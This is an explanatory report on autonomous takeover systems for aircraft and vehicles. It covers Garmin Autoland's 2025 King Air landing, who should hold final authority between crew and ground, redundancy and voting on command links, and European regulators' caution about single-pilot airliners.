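# Securing autonomous control of aircraft and vehicles: tamper resistance, authenticated communications and the difficulty of assurance

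## What does it mean for an automatic controller to take over from a human?

A takeover system can assume control of an aircraft or vehicle from the people operating it. Some takeover systems act by themselves, for instance when a pilot stops touching the controls. Others relay commands from a person on the ground over a command link, the radio or network connection that carries control instructions to a vehicle. Both kinds can save lives when a crew is incapacitated, but they also give attackers a new way to take control of the aircraft, by seizing or deceiving the controller.

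Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, is a civil example already in service. It picks an airport, flies a light aircraft there and lands it with nobody touching the controls. US regulators first certified it in 2020. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried it, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) cites only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

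### The King Air landing of 20 December 2025

That activation began over the Colorado mountains. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen at 1:43 pm with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin lost pressure rapidly and both pilots put on oxygen masks, according to a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. Emergency Descent Mode, a Garmin function that brings an aircraft down when cabin pressure falls, engaged automatically, and Autoland followed.

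According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, in any activation the autopilot and autothrottle next hold the wings level, or climb if terrain is close, while the software computes a destination and a route. It compares runway dimensions, wind and precipitation, using weather data from datalinks. In this case it chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The King Air flew a wide circle southeast of the field, lined up with runway 30 right, landed at 2:19 pm and braked to a stop.

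On the way, a synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and predicted an emergency landing in 19 minutes. The operator later said that both pilots were conscious, watching the system and ready to take back control.

The phrase "pilot incapacitation" comes from a fixed script. The *Emergency Autoland Overview*, published by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the sequence for other pilots. Autoland makes a Mayday call on activation, and 25 seconds later it sends a message with the words "pilot incapacitation", the chosen airport and the time to landing. Garmin included no separate announcement for a crew that is awake. The equipment detects whether anyone is pressing buttons, not whether the pilots are conscious. In the King Air, according to King Air Magazine, an advisory message appears after 20 minutes without a touch on the Garmin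 controls. The message turns amber a minute later, and Autoland starts 30 seconds after that. After a loss of pressure the process is shorter. The aircraft descends, the software checks for a response, and Autoland engages if none comes. "Incapacitation" therefore meant that nobody had given the expected input. The operator's statement leaves it unclear whether the pilots saw the prompt and let it time out, or found Autoland already flying and left it on.

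According to the record, they left the Garmin system alone because they were flying in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, they did not know why the pressure had been lost, and the system gave them an all-or-nothing choice.

Early reports described the event differently. The FAA's first statement, quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, said the aircraft landed after the pilot lost communication with air traffic control. Sweeney and Ali (2025) initially reported in ABC News's *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* that the pilot was incapacitated, based on the automated audio, and later corrected the story. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* carries a similar correction, which says that nobody had fallen unconscious and that there were two pilots.

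The operator has an obvious interest in an account where its crew chose well, but radio evidence independently supports the narrower point that somebody aboard was awake and talking. *King Air autolands in Colorado*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, noted that no human voice from the aircraft appears on the tower frequency. But a pilot flying nearby told AIN he had heard someone speaking through what sounded like an oxygen mask on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. The Air Current reported a recording in which one of the King Air's pilots explained that they could use only that frequency, and another voice added that switching would mean cancelling Autoland. The tower took the silence on its own frequency for a failed radio, but Autoland's control of the radio probably caused it. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) kept the operator's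 version when it returned to the event the following June.

### Where a controller connects

How much a takeover system can do depends on where in the control system engineers attach it. *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* (Driscoll, Roy and colleagues), a Honeywell and NASA study of airliners with one pilot aboard and support from the ground, divides aircraft control into three layers. The flight management system plans the journey from origin to destination. Below it, the autopilot holds altitude, heading and speed. The bottom layer consists of engine control and flight control, which moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft stable and pointing the right way. Each layer feeds the one below, so a turn in the route becomes a new heading, which becomes a bank of the wings.

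Commands to the top layer, such as a new destination, can usually arrive a little late without harm. Commands to the bottom layer need a fast link with very steady timing, but they carry more authority because the crew has fewer controls left with which to countermand them. A designer who wants to be able to overrule a hostile or confused pilot therefore has to send commands to a low layer, which requires a better link.

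The layers leave out many cockpit controls. Driscoll and colleagues list circuit breakers, fuel distribution, landing gear, brakes, de-icing and radio tuning among the controls that a full takeover system would also need, and note that misuse of each has contributed to at least one catastrophic event. Autoland also does more than steer. It chooses the airport, flies the approach, lowers the flaps and gear, brakes, shuts down the engines and, as the King Air's crew found, tunes the radio.

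Road engineers use a similar division. *Automated Driving*, from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, separates strategic decisions (destinations and waypoints), tactical ones (when to change lanes, turn or signal) and operational ones (steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road). The match with aircraft is loose, because an autopilot can hold a heading without monitoring other traffic, but a car must monitor traffic to change lanes. SAE counts only the tactical and operational parts as the "dynamic driving task", and its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) grades automation from Level 0, where the human does all of that task, to Level 5, full automation. Autoland also chooses the destination, a decision that the SAE scale doesn't cover.

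### Whether the human can take control back

An ordinary autopilot assists the crew by holding the settings the pilot has selected. When it meets conditions it cannot handle, it disconnects and returns control to the crew. This works only if the crew is ready. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the airspeed indicators failed, the autopilot handed control to unprepared pilots, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard.

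After Garmin's Autoland takes over, the crew can still cancel it with one press of the autopilot key or the red disconnect button on the control yoke. This lets a conscious pilot override a faulty controller, but it also lets a frightened passenger switch off a working one. According to AOPA's *Hands Off*, after Autoland is cancelled, a message explains how to restart it, in case a passenger hit the button by mistake. Garmin's aviation head, Phil Straub, told The Air Current that the company gave passengers a touchscreen for talking to air traffic control partly to keep their hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button.

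The King Air pilots also could not keep the automatic flying and have their radio back, because they could only cancel everything or nothing. The flight manual supplement omits facts that a supervising pilot would want in order to judge when to intervene, such as that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around for another attempt. Garmin and the FAA had not planned in any detail for pilots to supervise Autoland, since the manual restricts it to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation. The crew relied instead on a pilot's legal power to depart from the rules in an emergency.

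The remaining possibility is a controller that the people on board cannot override. Some have called for this since the hijackings of 11 September 2001, as a defence against hostile or suicidal pilots. However, the crew would then be unable to intervene if the controller was wrong or under an attacker's control.

### Accidents, attacks and the vocabulary for both

Safety concerns unintended harm, while security concerns deliberate harm. Driscoll and colleagues call these two sources of trouble "Murphy and Satan". An accident in 1999 prompted Garmin's work on Autoland. A Learjet lost cabin pressure, its pilots stopped answering, and nearly four hours later it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six aboard, including the golfer Payne Stewart. As an example of deliberate interference, people with radios sometimes pose as air traffic controllers and give pilots false instructions. Driscoll and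 colleagues cite 18 such cases in the United Kingdom in 1999.

Integrity means that a system does not act on wrong data or commands. If a corrupted message causes landing gear to extend at cruising speed, that is an integrity failure. Availability means that a system works when someone needs it, such as when Autoland must start after the pilot collapses.

Availability and integrity compete. Suppose a ground station sends each command to an aircraft over two independent radio paths, and the two copies disagree. A receiver built for availability accepts one copy and continues, while one built for integrity rejects both. Getting both properties takes at least three paths, so that two matching copies can outvote one that differs. Rejecting every copy is also safe only where doing nothing is safe. Landing gear, for example, must be up for fast flight and down for landing, so neither position is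 always safe.

Attackers go after these properties in different ways:

- Spoofing means sending false signals or messages that a receiver takes for real ones. A pilots' union paper on the site Cleared to Dream gives the example of phantom aircraft, which a false position broadcast can create.
- Jamming means drowning a signal in interference so that it cannot get through. If Autoland loses GPS, from jamming or any other cause, the aircraft flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns.
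- Tampering means altering the equipment's own software or data. The same union paper includes health-monitoring records that show an aircraft as fit when it needs repair.

### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators set lower probability limits for failures with more severe consequences. The most severe class is the catastrophic failure condition, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines for large aeroplanes as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. It also must not result from any single failure, however unlikely that failure seems.

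The figure goes back to British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth came from faults in aircraft systems. To avoid adding up every hazard, they assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and divided the allowance equally among them. In 2011 guidance, the FAA repeated the calculation for light single-engine aeroplanes, starting from their much worse accident record in poor visibility.

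| Step | Concorde | Light single-engine aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents per flight hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Share from aircraft systems | one tenth | one tenth |
| Allowance for all system failures | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Assumed catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Target for each condition | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

The one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) limit applies separately to each way of losing the aircraft, though people often misread it as covering the aircraft as a whole. Commuter aeroplanes must meet this limit, but the FAA set a less strict target of 10⁻⁸ for the class between them and light singles, which includes most aeroplanes over 6,000 pounds. The King Air is in this weight range.

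Garmin still argued for some relief. Straub told The Air Current that demanding availability at the 10⁻⁹ level would have put Autoland out of reach for the aircraft it was meant for. Regulators broadly agreed, though neither they nor Garmin would reveal which requirements they relaxed. Garmin's argument has force because even a fairly unreliable Autoland is much better than none, as a rough calculation shows. Driscoll and colleagues estimate that a UK pilot has about a 0.25% chance of becoming incapacitated each year. If a lone pilot flies 500 hours a year and all of that risk occurs in flight, there would be about five incapacitations per million flight hours, most of which would end in a crash. An Autoland that failed once in every hundred activations would cut that to roughly one crash in 20 million hours.

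Integrity requirements can't be relaxed in this way, because a controller that can wrongly take over a healthy aircraft can do so in any hour of any flight. Driscoll and colleagues argue that in ground-based takeover systems, the equipment that detects an incapacitated pilot must always be on, so its protection against wrong action must be full-time too. They allow a less strict standard for conventional autoland, which a crew engages for a particular landing. Garmin's version monitors for inactivity throughout the flight, so their argument for the stricter standard seems to apply to it too, though less strongly because it has a disconnect button.

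Very small probabilities also depend on failures being independent. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A takeover system wired into the flight controls, the engines and the landing gear connects equipment that used to fail separately, so one fault in it can affect all of them at once, as a coordinated attack would. The one-in-a-billion figure does not account for real attacks, because the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that its analysis covers.

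### What must hold before anyone relies on such a system

Each part of the King Air flight depended on a condition that might not have been met. The six prerequisites that follow apply to cars, drones and trains as much as to aircraft.

1. The designers have settled who holds final authority, meaning whose command prevails when the crew, the automation and a remote operator disagree. US rules give it to the pilot in command, and Autoland respects them because a pilot can cancel it.
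2. Commands are genuine. Autoland largely avoids this problem, since it starts from a button or its own monitoring and does not change its route on instructions from air traffic control. A controller that obeys a command link needs authentication, a check that each message came from the claimed sender and that nobody altered it.
3. The sensors deserve belief. A cabin-pressure reading set off the whole sequence over Colorado, and the landing relied on satellite positions and a stored terrain map. Authentication does not cover this: "pilot incapacitation" really did come from the King Air, and it was false.
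4. The computer runs the software that its makers approved. The checks on commands and sensors are themselves software, so an attacker who can rewrite the program can remove them.
5. The vehicle responds safely when any of these conditions fails. A car can often stop. An aircraft that flies straight on while it waits for GPS is using up fuel.
6. There is evidence for all of the above, strong enough for the harm at stake. One successful emergency landing is some evidence, but a system that failed one time in three would more likely than not have managed that too, and nobody was trying to deceive this one.

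## Who should have the final say, the people on board or the controller?

US rules give the pilot in command final authority, but this does not help when the person at the controls is a hijacker or a pilot who means to crash. The September 11 hijackings in 2001 and the Germanwings crash in 2015 prompted proposals to move final authority from the flight deck to a computer or to people on the ground.

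### After September 11 and Germanwings

Sixteen days after the hijackings, President George W. Bush told airline workers in Chicago that he was setting aside $500 million for aircraft security. He promised stronger cockpit doors, so that "our pilots will always be in command of the airplanes". He also promised to look at technology that would let controllers take over a distressed aircraft and land it by remote control (White House transcript, *At O'Hare, President Says "Get On Board"*, 2001).

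Airlines fitted the doors, and on 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320, Andreas Lubitz, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps. The French air accident investigator, BEA, lists 144 passengers and six crew on board in its summary, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone*, and all of them died. In its final report, quoted in China Daily's *Germanwings crash caused deliberately by mentally ill copilot* (2016), BEA blamed a "deliberate and planned action". Fitting a cockpit lock means deciding in advance that the person inside will prevail over the person outside, whichever of them is dangerous.

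Three weeks later Klaus Dieter Scheurle, head of the German air traffic control authority, urged the industry to develop equipment that would let ground staff take command of an airliner in an emergency and land it. He said similar technology already existed for drones, according to *Germanwings crash could prompt remote override tech review* (2015). But he did not call it the simplest solution and expected it only in the next decade, according to The Japan Times' *German air traffic controllers urge industry build radio controlled jetliners* (2015). Pilots' unions were sceptical. The German union said that remote control was open to abuse and that only the pilots in the cockpit have all the information. The British union worried that any remote control would be vulnerable. European airlines meanwhile adopted a cheaper remedy, a rule requiring two people in the cockpit at all times.

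### Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot

Boeing had by then worked out on paper how such a takeover could work, and it received a US patent for the idea in 2006. The European version of the filing, the European Patent Office's *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, starts from the problem that locked doors and armed guards both leave a decision to somebody a hijacker can threaten. A pilot, for example, may open the door to save a passenger's life. According to the filing, threats of violence become useless if nobody on board can alter the flight.

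The system has several triggers. Pilots can press a button, a sensor on the cockpit door can react to force above a set threshold, or somebody on the ground can send a signal. As FlightGlobal reported when Boeing received the US patent, the signal could travel by VHF radio or satellite from a government agency such as the CIA. What happens next is mostly a matter of switches:

1. One switch disconnects the cockpit controls from the flight computers.
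2. Another takes the system's electrical supply away from the circuit breakers that people on board can reach and routes it through breakers that they cannot. A battery can back this up.
3. The aircraft alerts the ground, and can also warn nearby traffic to keep clear.
4. It then follows commands from the ground, a route stored on board, or a route that software computes from satellite and inertial navigation. It can circle, avoid populated areas and land at a predetermined site such as a military airfield.

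In one version of the design, only a ground crew can switch the system off, after the aircraft has landed and officials have confirmed that the threat is over. In another, officials can release the aircraft remotely in flight, so anyone able to impersonate them could hand it back to the hijackers. The door sensor has a similar weakness. It would correctly go off if a captain tried to force his way back in past a suicidal colleague, but any passenger could also set it off by hitting the door hard enough.

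None of this is evidence that any airliner carries the system. An applicant can patent an invention without building or selling it, and Boeing's filing describes what the system "may" include and reports no flight test. The patent still came up in questions about Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, as in Mandour Law's *Patented Boeing Autopilot Technology Questioned in Missing Malaysia Flight MH370*. Supporting a theory that the system was involved would require maintenance records, wiring diagrams or the equipment itself.

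### Schneier's objection and the European projects

In July 2006 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that some 30 European businesses and research institutes were writing software to recover a hijacked aircraft remotely. The system would be controlled only from the ground, and even a computer hacker on board would be unable to bypass it. In *Remote-Control Airplane Software*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2006) asked about hackers on the ground, pointing out that such software makes it possible to hijack an aircraft without boarding it. He wrote that the project might be a good idea, but he hoped that someone was studying the new vulnerability.

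The magazine probably meant SAFEE, a European research project on hijack-proof airliners, judging by the number of partners. AviationPros' *Is a Non-Hijackable Plane Possible?* dates the project's launch to February 2004 and puts its budget at 35.8 million euros. According to the journalist Rob Coppinger, its members were already drawing up scenarios for cyber attack and remote hijacking in the first 18 months, including one in which a terrorist posed as an air traffic controller.

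SAFEE's coordinator, Daniel Gaultier, also described a more modest aim than Der Spiegel did. He told The Engineer's *Safe on a plane?* that his team had ruled out landing an aircraft by pushing a button on the ground. He said this was possible, but that pilots would oppose it, passengers would not like it, and air traffic systems would need a massive redesign.

A follow-on project, SOFIA, developed a function that disables the cockpit controls and lands the aircraft at a secure airport under a new flight plan. The plan can come from air traffic control, from a military aircraft alongside, or from the function's own computer. The project concluded that Europe would need an authority on the ground to take legal responsibility for the decisions, according to its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database.

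### One design cannot defeat both a rogue pilot and a rogue ground controller

In 2017, Driscoll and colleagues turned Schneier's worry into an argument about design, setting out seven ways to divide authority between the crew and the ground. "The ground" here includes any automation on the aircraft that works for the ground crew.

| In command | The other party | What the arrangement demands |
|---|---|---|
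| Crew | Ground on standby | Full-time equipment to detect incapacitation and raise the ground's authority |
| Crew | Ground as active second pilot | Some form of "eyes" for the ground, such as video over a high-capacity link |
| Ground | Crew as active second pilot | A fast and steady command link that is itself safety-critical |
| Ground | Crew on standby | The same link, and enough time for the crew to return if it fails |
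| Ground | Crew incapacitated | Full control without help from anyone on board |
| Ground | Crew hostile or suicidal | The means to defeat every dangerous act in the cockpit |
| Crew | Ground hostile | The means for the crew to shut the ground out |

Putting the ground in command can be dangerous even when nobody is hostile, because if the link fails, nobody controls the aircraft until the crew takes over. Driscoll and colleagues illustrate the delay with Aeroflot Flight 593, whose captain let his two children sit in the pilots' seats. His son accidentally disengaged part of the autopilot, and the children and the g-forces kept the crew from reaching the controls in time. All 75 people aboard died. A crew that reaches the controls may still need time to work out what is wrong. After an engine disintegrated on Qantas Flight 32, the five pilots who happened to be in the cockpit needed 50 minutes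 to sort out the warnings and assess the damage.

The last two rows of the table are the ones that exclude each other. The argument runs as follows:

1. When the crew and the ground give conflicting commands, the aircraft can obey only one of them.
2. Suppose the designers let the answer depend on the situation, so that the crew normally prevails but the ground prevails over a rogue crew. Someone or something must then judge which situation it is.
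3. Whoever makes that judgment can settle every conflict, and so holds final authority.
4. Designers therefore have to place final authority somewhere when they design the system, and it stays there for the life of the design.
5. If it lies with the ground, the system can stop a rogue pilot, but a rogue controller can overrule an honest crew. If it lies with the crew, the honest crew is safe from the ground and nobody can stop the rogue pilot.

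Suppose that on each of two flights, the ground reports that the captain is suicidal, and the captain replies that hackers have seized the ground station. The captain is lying on the first flight but telling the truth on the second. A rule that uses only these messages has to treat both flights alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

Independent evidence would help, such as a terrain map showing a mountain in the aircraft's path. But the equipment that weighs the evidence would then have final authority, and an attacker would target it. The argument therefore establishes that someone or something must have final authority and can misuse it, but not that every holder is equally dangerous. Driscoll and colleagues think giving final authority to the ground may well be worse, because a rogue controller does not have to die in the crash and can bring down more than one aircraft.

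### An incapacitated pilot can look like a hostile one

An airline could leave final authority with the crew and accept the small risk of a suicidal pilot, which is roughly today's arrangement with two pilots aboard. Driscoll and colleagues argue that an airliner with one pilot does not have this option. The system has to cope when its only pilot collapses, and that pilot may still be moving the controls. Seizures have made pilots push a rudder pedal to its limit and then jam a foot against it, and pilots with dementia have operated controls without knowing what they were doing. To save the aircraft, the system must block such inputs, some of which look hostile, and this means overriding a pilot who is conscious and moving.

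Driscoll and colleagues conclude that the incapacitated pilot is not a significantly easier problem than the malicious one, which seems slightly too strong. A pilot having a seizure is unlikely to pull the right circuit breakers in the right order, or to wait until the aircraft is low. Protecting against random movements should be easier than protecting against a saboteur who knows the aircraft. Dementia and confusion are harder, since a confused pilot can still carry out a practised sequence, including the one that cancels the override.

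*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) compares American accident records from 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Sudden medical collapse happens less than once per million flight hours, but pilots in a large survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours. The survey figure is rough at best, because it relies on memory and seems to include ordinary exhaustion, but it suggests that partly incapacitated pilots, whose inputs are the hardest to interpret, are far more common than unconscious ones.

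### Can a different arrangement avoid the choice?

One proposal is shared approval, in which several parties must consent to an override. For example, two control centres, each with its own link to the aircraft, might have to agree, so that one rogue controller could not seize it. Driscoll and colleagues consider such a redundant ground crew and insist that its members be totally independent. Driscoll's slides on the same research, *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, add that this redundancy can improve only integrity. It cannot also improve availability, because either centre can block a rescue by staying silent.

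Shared approval gives final authority to a group and makes an attack harder, but it doesn't settle whether the crew or the ground should prevail. If the captain belongs to the group and has a veto, a suicidal captain will use it. Otherwise, enough of the ground parties acting together can overrule a healthy crew, and so can one attacker who has compromised all of those parties.

An on-board controller with no remote link would shut out Schneier's remote hijacker, at least during the flight. Air traffic controllers consulted by the SOFIA project preferred to let the aircraft choose its own airport, because negotiating a route took longer and was more complicated, but in that version the aircraft still reported its choice to the ground. SOFIA also considered an aircraft with no data link, which had to choose a destination before it knew whether the runway was usable, then rely on broadcast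 airport information to find out. The project's safety assessment found the version without a data link very difficult to make safe enough.

The crew would also face a computer with final authority. Driscoll applies the exclusion argument to any high-authority "pilot assistance", including equipment wholly on board, and asks why it should be less prone to going bad than a crew. To attack such equipment, someone would have to alter its software before the flight or feed its sensors false signals. Doing this to many aircraft at once is probably harder than misusing a live link, unless they all receive the same corrupted update.

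Automatic ground-collision avoidance needs much less authority. SAFEE studied a system that would pull up an aircraft that was heading for terrain, and a list of sensitive areas, such as nuclear plants, that the aircraft could not enter. The idea may also deter hijackers. According to The Engineer, the 9/11 Commission reported that Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers, ruled out Airbus aircraft because he mistakenly believed their autopilots prevented them from crashing into the ground.

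A system like this divides authority by action instead of by person, giving the computer the final say over a descent into a mountain and the crew the final say over everything else. It might well have interrupted the Germanwings descent. A false activation at cruising altitude would probably do limited harm, though one during a landing could do much more. The crew is still excluded within that small area, so the computer would overrule a pilot who was right if its terrain reading was wrong. A suicidal pilot would also still have other methods, such as cutting off the fuel.

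Robotaxis offer the most promising comparison. When a driverless car meets something it cannot interpret, such as a police officer waving traffic around a crash, it can request help from a person in an operations centre. The person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. The industry calls this remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. A rogue adviser can mislead or delay the car but cannot drive it into a wall, provided that the software checks the advice against the car's own sensors.

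The software has final authority, and passengers can only request a stop. This is tolerable largely because a car can usually pull over and wait if its software rejects the advice it receives. An aircraft that rejects bad advice still has to land, using whatever information it has left.

Each of these arrangements gives a person or a system the final say. They differ in how many vehicles a single attacker could reach and how much harm one false command could do, and a designer can reduce both.

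### How far an override has to reach

To defeat a rogue pilot, a takeover system must take away much more than the control column. It must also take away the landing gear and the fuel controls, which can shift the aircraft's centre of gravity or dump the fuel. Driscoll also lists the flaps, which a pilot could set differently on each wing, and the critical circuit breakers on the cockpit ceiling. He suspects that supporters of takeover systems have considered only the path from the stick and rudder to the control surfaces.

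Driscoll and colleagues sketch two ways to wire an override that reaches everything. In the design they call the "Porcupine", a separate wire runs from central override boxes to every point where the system must intercept a signal. They doubt that the boxes would have enough surface for all the connections. The alternative puts a small agent inside each aircraft subsystem and links the agents by a new, highly dependable network. Both designs are expensive and intrude on equipment that regulators have already certified.

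It is harder to decide what each intercepted control should do when the override itself fails. Engineers like to design machines that default to a safe state, such as a train whose brakes engage when they lose air pressure. Many aircraft controls, like the landing gear, have no such state. Nor do circuit breakers, because a breaker has to open if a fault downstream could start a fire, but stay closed if it feeds equipment that the flight depends on. Either switching everything off or leaving everything alone could therefore destroy the aircraft.

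The standard way to tolerate a breaker failure is to replace the single breaker with four, arranged in two parallel branches with two breakers in series on each. If one breaker sticks closed, the other on its branch can still open that branch, and if one sticks open, the other branch still carries the current. An airliner has a great many breakers, which Driscoll and colleagues expect to make retrofitting prohibitively expensive. Four breakers are also awkward to control with three computers, and the easiest solution is to add a fourth computer.

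Another reason to want four computers in the override is that the intercepted systems often have to act together, so the computers must agree on what to do. One of them may have a Byzantine fault, which shows different symptoms to different observers. Suppose computers A, B and C must agree on whether to lower the landing gear, and A is faulty. It sends "lower" to B and "wait" to C. When B and C tell each other what they received, C reports receiving "wait". B can't tell whether A sent two different messages or C is misreporting what A sent, and C has the same problem with B's report.

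Adding a fourth computer, D, solves this problem. If A is faulty and sends "lower" to B and D but "wait" to C, the three healthy computers pass on what they received. Each ends up with two copies of "lower" and one of "wait", so all three lower the gear. If A is healthy and C misreports, B and D still outvote C. Leslie Lamport and colleagues proved in 1982 that it takes at least four units to tolerate one such fault, and 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* of them. Driscoll adds that the units need three independent communication paths.

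The proof assumes that a faulty unit can misreport what another unit sent. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, three computers can be enough, but their agreement then depends on keeping the signing keys secret.

### What voting achieves, and what a shared key undoes

The command link faces the trade-off between availability and integrity described earlier. To estimate how large that trade-off is, suppose that in any hour each channel has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of going silent and a 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance of sending wrong data. Suppose also that the channels fail independently and, pessimistically, that two wrong messages always match.

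If the receiver acts on data from either channel, it gets nothing only when both go silent, which has probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. But wrong data on either channel can get through, so the probability of acting on wrong data is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, double that of a single channel.

A receiver that **requires both** channels acts only on two matching messages. It does harm only if both channels are wrong, which has probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. But trouble on either channel stops it from acting, with probability 2 × (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵) = 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

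The receiver acts when any two of three messages match. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that two channels are wrong together is about 3 × (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The probability that too few healthy channels remain is about 3 × (1.1 × 10⁻⁴)² = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸.

| Rule | No usable command, per hour | Acts on wrong data, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Accept either | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
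| Require both | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Two of three | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If a wrong command could destroy the aircraft, the limit on such commands is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The voting rule that accepts either message exceeds this limit by a factor of 20,000, while the other two rules meet it.

Silence is less serious because it matters only when somebody needs the link. At the earlier rough rate of five incapacitations per million hours for a lone pilot, even a single channel would be both needed and silent only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the time. This agrees with Driscoll and colleagues, who say that one channel may be enough for availability but that integrity takes at least two. Each channel also needs a second antenna, because the aircraft's body can block a radio signal during some manoeuvres, so an aircraft with three channels must have room for six antennas.

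If all three channels use the same secret key to authenticate commands, an attacker who steals it and can transmit on two of the channels can send the same false command on both. The receiver will obey because the messages match. If such an attack succeeded once in a million hours, the probability of acting on a wrong command would rise from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁶, more than 3,000 times higher. Adding a fourth or fifth channel with the same key would barely change this probability. To keep the total below 10⁻⁹, such an attack would have to succeed less than once in about 1.4 billion hours.

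The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, because theft isn't random in the way that the failure of worn-out components is. Once somebody has the key, they can send false commands to every aircraft that shares it until its owners replace it. Giving each channel a separate key restores most of the benefit of voting, as long as the attacker cannot steal all the keys from the same place.

### The cost, and the European regulator's position

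Driscoll and colleagues end by asking whether replacing first officers with ground operators would save an airline money. They put a first officer's salary at just over $100,000 a year. One ground operator might look after five aircraft in calm conditions, but an aircraft with an incapacitated or hostile pilot would need one person's full attention. For 20 aircraft, they allow four ground operators, one more for emergencies and another to cover breaks. These six people would replace 20 first officers, saving 70%, or about $70,000 per aircraft per year plus benefits.

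That figure leaves out staff to guard against a rogue ground operator. If a second ground crew had to confirm every action, as Driscoll suggests for integrity, 12 people would replace 20 and the saving would fall to about $40,000.

The override, however, would be at least four-fold redundant and reach into most of the avionics. Aviation rates its most critical software and electronics Level A, and Driscoll and colleagues say the override would have to be "Level A+" because its failure could disable all the critical systems at once. They expect it to cost more than the original avionics, and ground stations and perhaps new satellites would add to that cost. They conclude that single-pilot airliners do not seem economically viable, at least in the short term, when airlines would have to modify existing aircraft.

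They give no price for the equipment, so this is more a judgment about magnitudes than a calculation. They also concede that new designs would be cheaper to equip, for example where an electronic fuse box has replaced the individual breakers. Driscoll thinks such a system might be accepted sooner on cargo flights, small charter aircraft or restricted routes.

European regulators are also cautious about reducing the number of pilots in the cockpit. EU rules require two pilots for commercial flights in turbojets, and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, possibly as a step towards single-pilot airliners. EASA ended its study in 2025 and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the cruise-only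 arrangement is as safe as two pilots. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) noted that the agency had already signalled this result in January 2025.

The evidence came partly from flight simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe an experiment in which 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In another, a lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. An automatic monitor would also have to match a human colleague at noticing incapacitation. In a 1971 study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation simulated by the person beside them. No single instrument can yet detect every form of incapacitation.

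These results call for some caution because one of the experiments had few participants and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the monitoring systems they plan to install. The study therefore found a lack of proof that the idea is safe, not proof that it is dangerous. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further and doubts that anyone could ever manage the new threats well enough. Its members' jobs are at stake, but it agrees with the regulator about the present evidence.

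EASA has postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). Until then, the agency wants to develop new cockpit technology with two pilots still flying. In the longer term, it would consider a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the pilots' alertness and includes an unspecified solution to security threats. The proposal to reduce crews only during cruise would leave one pilot alone at the controls for two hours or more at a time. Rutten and colleagues warn that the resting pilot might not be able to get back to the cockpit during a hijacking, depending on where the bunk is.

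## How can a vehicle tell that a command is genuine?

An override that lets a ground station command an aircraft depends on a radio link, and the aircraft's antenna picks up any transmitter that is near or powerful enough. The receiver must therefore distinguish that station's commands from all others. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets standards for the command links of remotely piloted aircraft in *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which requires that the aircraft can confirm "unambiguously and at any time" that an authorised station controls it.

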